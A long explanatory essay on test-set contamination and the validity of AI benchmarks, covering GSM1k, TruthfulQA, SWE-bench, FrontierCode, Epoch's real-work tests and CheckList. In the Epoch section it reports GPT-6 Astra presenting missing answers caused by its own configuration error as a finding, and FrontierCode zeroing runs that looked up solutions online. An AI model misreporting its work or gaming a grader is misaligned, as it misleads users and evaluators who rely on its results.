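| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
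| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7 | 89.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, and the frontier models of the time lost little or nothing. Even the models that dropped the most could solve new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, close to the GSM1k score of a Llama model more than 25 times its size.

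The margin of error on each drop is about 4 points for a model that scores near 50% and 2.3 points for one near 90%, so a single 3-point drop means little. A pattern across a family of models is better evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, although most of those drops shrank with the other prompt. The prompt made an even bigger difference to a DeepSeek mathematics model, which scored 3.1 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k with the standard prompt but 6.4 points lower with the other. Switching to the other prompt raised its GSM8k score from 19% to 76%, so the standard prompt had probably led it to write answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

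### Had the models memorised GSM8k?

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and usually a higher one to text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to the GSM8k test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops. The team reports 0.36 as both the rank correlation and its square, *r*². It seems more likely to be the correlation, because Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was only 0.29. If so, *r*² is about 0.13, and most of the variation in the drops has some other explanation.

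Several models didn't fit the pattern. The two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest log-probabilities of all the models, but similar drops. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops and a fairly low log-probability. Its developers had used synthetic worked solutions to train a second model that graded its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on information about GSM8k solutions. The Llemma models had high log-probabilities but almost no drop. Their developers published the training data and found only a few GSM8k examples in it.

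So contamination is probably not the only cause of the drops. Developers may also have collected training problems that resemble GSM8k, or used GSM8k scores to choose which version of a model to release (adaptive overfitting).

### A new version of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, such as that bathing in tomato juice removes skunk smell. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of one TruthfulQA category rebuilt by hand. TruthfulQA's builders had kept some questions because an early version of GPT-3 got them wrong. That model is no longer available to repeat the selection, so Haimes, Wenner and colleagues left those questions out.

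The new questions had to pass four tests. The new set failed a test if it showed a statistically significant difference from the old set.

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release had to score about the same on both sets.
- A BERT classifier trained to tell old questions from new ones had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
- A program that converts questions into lists of numbers had to find the questions in each set about as similar to one another as in random mixtures of the two sets.
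- People who saw two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They were right 31.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-4 lost 11.1 points, GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. An earlier study had hidden one of the wrong options in TruthfulQA questions and asked these three models to fill it in. GPT-4 reproduced it word for word 12% of the time, GPT-3.5 10% and Mistral 7B 15%, so they had very probably seen at least some of the benchmark. Mistral 7B had the highest rate and the smallest drop, but three models are too few to show a relationship.

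The test of difficulty is the weak point. The older models' scores on the two sets differed by only 1.2 to 3.3 points, but for two of the three models the margin of error was 7.4 or 8.0 points, so the test could have missed a real difference in difficulty of several points.

Two tests that are equally hard for weak models may also not be equally hard for strong ones. Haimes and colleagues give the example of two mathematics exams, one covering all the school years and the other covering only the early years and university. A young pupil would get similar marks on both, but a school leaver wouldn't. They tried to reduce the problem by giving the old models example questions and more than one attempt, but this can't turn a weak model into a strong one. TruthfulQA was also written first, so it could use any of the well-known misconceptions. If the replacement questions rely on more obscure ones,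 GPT-4 could score lower on them even if it had never seen the original test.

Haimes and colleagues consider their results conclusive proof that scores are inflated. The reproduced options do show that models had seen the questions, but the size of the inflation is much less certain. Haimes and colleagues also applied some of the same tests to 50 published GSM1k problems, and a classifier could tell these from GSM8k problems slightly better than chance. By this standard GSM1k isn't a perfect match for GSM8k either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

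### Models that recite the test

These studies used models from 2024 or earlier and inferred contamination from lower scores on new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and GAIR, provides more direct evidence. The researchers studied four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

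Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write the next questions of the test in order, with their answers. In the Python test HumanEval, it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the original problems. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its options and the reference answer exactly, apart from capitalization and spacing. The table gives the percentage of questions leaked in four of the 20 benchmarks. The last two rows show each model's average score on all 20, before and after the researchers marked every leaked question wrong.

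| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8k | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA-Main | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.6 |
| Average score | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, with an adjusted average of 68.6. That is not an estimate of its real ability, because the adjustment treats every leaked problem as one it couldn't have solved by itself. On HumanEval, this lowers its score from 100% to 3.7%. If it could have solved two thirds of the leaked questions it got right, its average would be about 79.6, close to the unadjusted scores of Hy3-preview and MiMo.

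The strict rule also misses some exposure, so a rate of zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which has the same problems as HumanEval but more thorough checks. The rate is probably low because HumanEval+ has its own reference solutions, but a model that has memorised the HumanEval solutions still has an advantage on it. The rule can also overstate exposure. All four models seemed to leak 13% to 14% of the WinoGrande benchmark, but its questions come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that has just read one question can work out the other.

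The same researchers found signs that a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had been exposed to Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out through a computer's command line. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and hidden checks require each voice to stay within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges, which the instructions don't mention. During normal work, it stated such hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An AI judge made these counts, and a model might guess some rules from general knowledge, so this evidence is weaker than if the model had recited the test.

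### Does contamination change the ranking?

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on the original questions from four benchmarks and on paraphrases of those questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. When newly written questions replaced the paraphrases, the correlation was 0.972.

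Xiao and Cheng tested whether their method could detect contamination in models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on the paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases' difficulty. Models trained only on the benchmarks' legitimate training sets showed no such advantage. In the GSM8k ranking, two of the contaminated models fell 10 and 17 places when the questions were paraphrased. The method missed models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but testing with the newly written questions identified them.

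Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination had raised the public models' scores by similar amounts. But they measured each model's advantage relative to a Llama 2 model's, and the median difference of zero would also fit if most of the models had little contamination. The models were also fairly old, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. ERNIE's fall from first to last shows how much a ranking can change when one model has seen far more of the tests than the others.

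### How much does exposure raise a score?

Finding test questions in the training data doesn't show how much they raised a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect in a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task has a missing value and four options for it, only one of which makes the program work correctly. The correct option can't be worked out from the task, because Singh assigned it in a private list under a code unique to that task.

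Singh then trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Each task's answer was therefore in the training data of only one version, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain the results.

| Model | Tasks | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8 | 28.1 | +3.2 |
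| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | +7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0 | 35.7 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | +4.3 |

Models that had not seen the answers could only guess, and they scored about 25%. Exposure clearly raised scores, but the gains were small given that each answer appeared 64 times in the training data. If a model remembers a share *r* of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 25 + 75*r* per cent. By that formula, the exposed models remembered between 4% and 14% of the answers. The gains also depend on how strongly Singh trained the models, so subtracting them from scores on other benchmarks would be a mistake.

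The model kept an advantage of 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks, and of 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh also renamed the tables and data fields. This is less surprising given that every reworded task kept the code that the model had learned to connect with the answer. Still, it shows that paraphrasing a test doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of having seen it.

Other ways to protect a benchmark have drawbacks too. Keeping the questions private, as Zhang and colleagues did at first, prevents outsiders from checking the results. Replacing the questions regularly makes it harder to compare models over time. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that builders publish the intermediate numbers a model computes from each question instead of the text. A model could then answer the questions but not train on them. This would require a reliable way to translate those numbers from one model's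 internal format to another's.

### Clean data or strong ability?

Zhang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why frontier models' scores dropped so little on GSM1k. Their developers may have been more careful to keep GSM8k out of the training data, or the models may be so good at arithmetic that having seen the problems makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

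A simple calculation shows why the results can't settle the matter. Seeing a problem in training can only help a model that would otherwise get it wrong. Suppose that a model solves a share *a* of new problems, and that exposure lets it solve a share *m* of the others when they appear in the old test. Then

GSM8k score − GSM1k score = (1 − *a*) × *m*

Phi-2 failed about half of the new problems and dropped about 6 points, so *m* would be about one eighth. With the same *m*, Mistral Large would drop 1.8 points and GPT-4o 0.9 points, both less than the models' margins of error (2.8 and 2.0 points). These two models could therefore have been as heavily exposed as Phi-2 without any visible effect, which makes contamination hard to detect with a benchmark that models have nearly mastered.

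Strong ability helps only on questions whose answers the model can work out. GPT-4 can calculate the price of a shopping trip, but it has to know whether tomato juice removes a smell. This may be one reason it lost 11 points on TruthfulQA and nothing on GSM1k. Larger models may also memorise more. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pre-trained dozens of models on data with different numbers of copies of MATH, a harder mathematics test. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which is evidence against the idea that exposure matters less as models grow.

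A model might also have seen the test and forgotten it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and showed them some benchmark questions as many as 144 times. The effect of this exposure could disappear if training continued beyond five times the amount of data that the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model's size. Many modern models train for at least that long. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports a lot of forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions was still statistically significant at five times the recommended amount. ERNIE's recitations show that a recent model can still have whole test sets memorized when pre-training ends.

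Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that exposure may raise scores on the new test as well. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. The model's score rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on those questions, and to 87.3% on the half it had not seen. Someone comparing the two halves, as one compares GSM8k with GSM1k, would have found a gap of 0.6 points and concluded that nothing was wrong. Yet the model's score on a related test of detective puzzles didn't improve.

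That related test is a weak check, because Olmo was close to guessing on it from the start. The effect also varied between benchmarks. Near-copies of the ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, while near-copies of MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real gain in programming skill. But a small gap between an old test and a close imitation shows only that the model does about as well on new questions of the same kind, not that it would do as well on a different test of the same ability.

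A small gap on GSM8k is good news for someone who wants a model to solve similar problems, whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the same developer reports a score on a harder benchmark. If the gap was small because the training data didn't contain the test, the developer probably took similar care with other tests. If it was small because the model was already so good at arithmetic that seeing the test made little difference, its score on problems it can't yet solve could still be inflated.

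## Do coding agents do as well on fresh tasks as on SWE-bench?

School arithmetic problems are short and similar, so GSM1k could make each new problem about as hard as an old one. Fixes to real software range from a one-line correction to a rewrite across many files, so it is much harder to build a new set that matches the difficulty of an old one.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known collection of repairs to real software. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Users of these projects report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer who resolves an issue submits the new code as a pull request, which the project's maintainers decide whether to merge. In each task, the model gets the text of a real issue and the repository (the project's files) as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of code changes). The model usually works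 as an agent, which means a program lets it read files, run commands and revise its work over many steps.

The patch succeeds if it passes every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others already pass on the old code and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

Some of the original tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests required details missing from it. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks to filter out such cases. OpenAI released the remaining 500 tasks as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers soon quoted it in most announcements of new models.

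### The same agent on newer issues

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, a set of 1,319 tasks from 93 Python repositories. The tasks come from issues that users posted between January 2024 and April 2025. The team adapted SWE-bench's collection script and automated the rest of the process. A language-model agent installs each repository as it stood at the time. A task enters the benchmark if at least one test fails before the human fix and passes after it, with the same result on repeated runs.

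The best combination Zhang and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in an agent framework called OpenHands. It solved 19.25% of the new tasks. At the time, the best entries on the public ranking for SWE-bench Verified were above 60%, but many of them used far more attempts per task. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own combination on Verified with the same settings, and it solved 43.20%. With settings matched, the gap is about 24 points, compared with more than 40 if the top ranking entries are used.

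They also separated the new tasks by repository, since eight of the 93 repositories were already in SWE-bench.

| Tasks | Number | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 43.20 |
| New issues, repositories used by SWE-bench | 216 | 22.96 |
| New issues, other repositories | 1,103 | 18.89 |

Zhang and colleagues take both differences as signs that agents may be overfit to SWE-bench.

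### Harder tasks, unfamiliar repositories or exposure?

Unfamiliar repositories can't explain most of the gap, because about 20 of the 24 points are lost between Verified and new issues in repositories that SWE-bench already used. The remaining difference of 4.1 points between the two groups of repositories could be chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points either way. The margin is probably wider than that, because two projects, matplotlib and pylint, supply 142 of the 216 tasks.

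Comparing repositories by size gives better evidence that familiarity had some effect. The agent rarely solved more than 5% of the tasks in repositories with over 500 files. Most of the 216 tasks come from repositories of that size, yet the agent solved 23% of them, so something about these projects made them easier than their size suggests. Developers may have tuned agents on SWE-bench, but matplotlib is also one of the most widely used Python libraries, and any model trained on public code will know it well. That knowledge would be just as useful to someone who really works on matplotlib.

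The larger problem with the comparison is that the two benchmarks differ in difficulty. The human fixes in SWE-bench-Live change 103 lines of code on average, with a median of 24. The average was about 17 in a sample of 95 issues from Verified, which the research organisation METR used for a study described below. Tasks with larger fixes were much harder for the agent. On SWE-bench-Live, it solved 48% of the tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines or at least three files, and none whose fix changed seven files or more.

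Suppose, using invented proportions, that 80% of a benchmark's tasks are of the easy kind, which the agent solves 48% of the time, and 20% are of the hard kind, which it solves 10% of the time. The agent would score 40%, but if the proportions were reversed, it would score 18%. The mix of tasks could therefore produce a gap about as large as the real one without any overfitting or exposure.

A much larger study, *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026), also links success to the size and shape of the task. Al-Haque and Johnson took records of one open model's attempts at 45,769 tasks from other collections and tried to predict success from properties of the human fix, the repository and the issue text. Given one task that the agent solved and one that it didn't, their best predictor would rank the solved one as easier about 86% of the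 time. The most predictive properties were how scattered the edits were and how big the repository was.

The tasks in Verified were also checked more carefully. Engineers removed unfair ones, while SWE-bench-Live's automatic pipeline checks only that the human fix makes the tests pass. A test can pass this check and still reject every other correct fix. If half of SWE-bench-Live's tasks were unfair in this way, an agent that solves 43.2% of fair tasks would score 21.6%. Half is probably too many, but the engineers kept fewer than a third of the tasks they reviewed for Verified.

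The results by date are weak evidence that exposure to the fixes in training didn't help the agent much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included fixes from early 2024 but hardly any from 2025. If having seen the fix helped much, the agent should have done better on the older issues. Its success rate stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter, dipping at the end of 2024 and then recovering. We can infer little about Verified itself from this, because people had copied and discussed its tasks far more than ordinary issues from 2024.

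The study shows that 43% was a poor forecast of performance on newer issues from a wider range of projects, but not why. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would have to match the new issues to those in Verified by the size of the fix and have engineers review them the same way.

These scores are also old, so we can't assume that current agents still lose 24 points on newer issues. By February 2026 the best score on Verified was 80.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer tasks meant to replace Verified, the best score was 23.3% at first, but eight months later a model reached 80.3%. That result can't show that agents lose nothing on newer issues, because the main set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks is also public and OpenAI later found that many of the tasks are faulty.

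### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It cited models' prior exposure to the tasks, which raises scores, and faulty tests, which lower them.

The first evidence of exposure came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the point that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of Django, the web framework the task uses, so the model had apparently memorized the release notes. That kind of help isn't available to a developer fixing a new bug, because the release notes haven't been written yet.

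OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in Verified, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced details of the issue along with the correct new code and its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked questions and might have revealed some, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks.

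These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say for how many of the 500 tasks, or how much this raised their scores. Its conclusion that better scores on Verified no longer reflect meaningful progress goes further than this evidence supports. The rise it discussed was small, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and some of it could easily be real improvement.

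The audit of the tests covered 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the 82, the tests require details that a correct fix needn't have. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the issue doesn't mention, such as the fixes for two other bugs that the same pull request resolved.

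The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tasks are more common among those. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in Verified, which is still more than the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't check whether the tasks that o3 solved reliably had tests that let wrong patches through.

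If the 82 tasks can't be passed without remembered details or lucky guesses, the highest score possible without them is 83.6%, and 80.9% is close to that. If the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are also among the 82, remembered details or lucky guesses added 6.2 points to its score, while the other 51 tasks may have lowered it by up to 10.2 points for work the model could do. Exposure may also have raised its score on the fair tasks by an unknown amount. The final score could therefore overstate or understate how often the model can fix an issue of this kind.

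### The replacement had the same faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead because it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, but it later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and experienced engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

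This audit also counted tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers judged this the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The other faults, such as overly strict tests and misleading instructions, mostly make a task harder to pass than it should be.

The engineers judged that about 25% of the tasks had faults that could lower scores. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that the engineers called broken. It may have guessed what the tests required from the repository's conventions, or it may have seen the original fix. This makes results on broken tasks hard to interpret.

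OpenAI attributes the faults to how both benchmarks were made. Developers wrote the issues, fixes and tests for each other, often after a long discussion, and a test written to check one particular change is a poor standard for judging other solutions. Collecting newer issues the same way would avoid exposure for a while but reproduce these faults. OpenAI now hopes experienced developers will write tasks specifically for benchmarks.

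### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does. Maintainers also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions, and fixes the problem in the right place. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by five models from 2024 and 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed the hidden tests. The reviewers weren't told whether a patch came from a person or a model.

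Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model whose patches would be merged for 34% of the issues gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the share of issues with a patch that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share with a patch that passed the tests, averaged over the five models. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even allowing for the reviewers' strictness. Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch broke other code or failed to fix the issue, so the tests had missed a functional error.

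The adjustment is less certain than the reported margins imply, because METR doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68% baseline. With 47 patches, that figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points, so an acceptance rate of 34% could mean an adjusted rate anywhere from 42% to 62%. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. But METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, a common reason for rejecting a pull request, which favoured the models.

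METR interprets the gap cautiously because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally revises a rejected patch and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. Some evidence suggested that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release.

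The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because METR checked whether the tests had rejected a correct patch, while OpenAI checked whether they could, on tasks chosen because a strong model often failed them. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong. One in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and the sample came from only three repositories.

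### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark that tests whether code meets maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. The benchmark grades solutions with tests and a rubric, a weighted list of criteria. A solution that misses any blocking criterion gets zero.

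Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, describes a harder version. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blocking criteria, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For instance, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a related part has the same bug, and the agent should fix both. The table gives each model's score at its best setting.

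| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

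Cognition deliberately made the tasks harder, so these drops don't measure how much the older scores were inflated. But if every model had faced harder tasks of the same kind, their scores should have fallen by similar amounts on the probit scale, and they didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 fell by about 0.23 and Kimi K3 by about 0.78. The comparison is rough because the scores are averages of rubric points, not plain accuracies, but a single change in difficulty doesn't explain the gap well. Either the new version tests abilities that the old one hardly tested, such as thoroughness in large changes, or some developers had tuned their models more closely to tasks like those in version 1.1. We can't tell which from these scores. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 10 points on the old version to nearly 28 on the new, which matters to anyone choosing a model for large, loosely described jobs.

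A score of 45.5% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 45.5% of the solutions, since a solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition publishes a separate pass rate for that version and gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up a solution online. The standard may also be stricter than ordinary practice. For 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found mistakes in the merged code. Scoring the original human code on the same criteria, as METR did with its reviewers, would show how much of the missing 54.5 points is due to the models.

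### Tasks from one organisation's own work

Epoch AI moved further from benchmarks by testing models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' output against the criteria they would apply to a human employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks. The best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

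Every one of those outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about what those models could do. A report with that error is worse than an unfinished one, because a reader might believe it. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

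A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

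A model can meet most of the criteria on average without fully completing any task. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65%, that falls to about 1%. Real failures aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a rise from 65% to 82% may save an employee a lot of correcting even though the model still can't be left to do the job alone.

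"None of the tasks" also depends on which tasks are counted. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test difficult, but the result then describes only the remaining work, not everything the staff used to do. The averages are also a weak guide to other workplaces because they come from about a dozen tasks at a single research group. The 17-point difference between two models that tie on the index is harder to dismiss, since both did the same tasks and had the same graders.

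## Do templates and hand-written tests cover what test sets miss?

An average score, even on real work, doesn't show which basic skills a model lacks. Software engineers look for such faults with behavioural testing, in which they give a program inputs that exercise one function at a time and check the outputs without looking at the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this practice to language systems in a method called CheckList.

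### A grid of abilities and test types

A CheckList tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities that most language tasks require and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten abilities, including vocabulary, negation, names, the order of events, resistance to typos, and working out who did what to whom. The examples below are for sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

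A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. The tester usually generates them from a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". With two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), three verbs ("love", "like", "enjoy") and four things ("food", "flight", "service", "seat"), this template produces 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 sentences, and the correct label for each is negative.

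An invariance test changes a detail of the input that shouldn't affect the answer. If a customer's tweet asks an airline to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" shouldn't alter the sentiment. The model fails if its answer changes and its probability moves by more than 0.1.

A directional expectation test changes an input in a way that should push the model's answer in one direction, or at least not in the other. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline shouldn't make the tweet more positive, so the model fails if the positive score it gives the tweet rises by more than 0.1.

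Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers with each other, so they don't need labelled examples. A tester can run them on any real text, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with unlabelled tweets to airlines.

### Failures behind high scores

They tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. They also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, which had been fine-tuned on the film-review dataset SST-2 and scored 92.7% and 94.8% on it. The table shows each model's failure rate on some of the tests.

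| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative adjectives | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
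| "This aircraft is not private" | Minimum functionality | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

About 18% of the sentences in SST-2's validation set contain a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly, but it failed 84.8% of the template sentences that end with a negation. These results are compatible because a film review often contains other clues to the reviewer's opinion, while the meaning of the template sentence depends entirely on the negation.

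Some high failure rates reflect a mismatch in labels rather than a lack of ability. One test used neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but BERT and RoBERTa had learned only the labels positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral if the probability of positive was between one third and two thirds. The two models' results on that test mostly reflect this mismatch.

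The method also found model failures on other tasks. On a benchmark for detecting duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa scored higher than people. Yet BERT failed on 98.0% of a set of question pairs that differ only in "before" and "after", such as whether it is unhealthy to eat before 10pm or after 10pm. A larger version of BERT, with an F1 of 93.2 on the reading test SQuAD, got every question wrong in a test of negated questions. For example, given that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, it answered incorrectly when asked who is not an actor.

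The reading model also had a gender bias. When a passage said that a man was not a doctor but a woman was, the model wrongly named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. When the sexes were swapped, it wrongly named the woman 3.2% of the time. The difference is good evidence of bias because the two sets of sentences are otherwise the same.

### Two studies of people using CheckList

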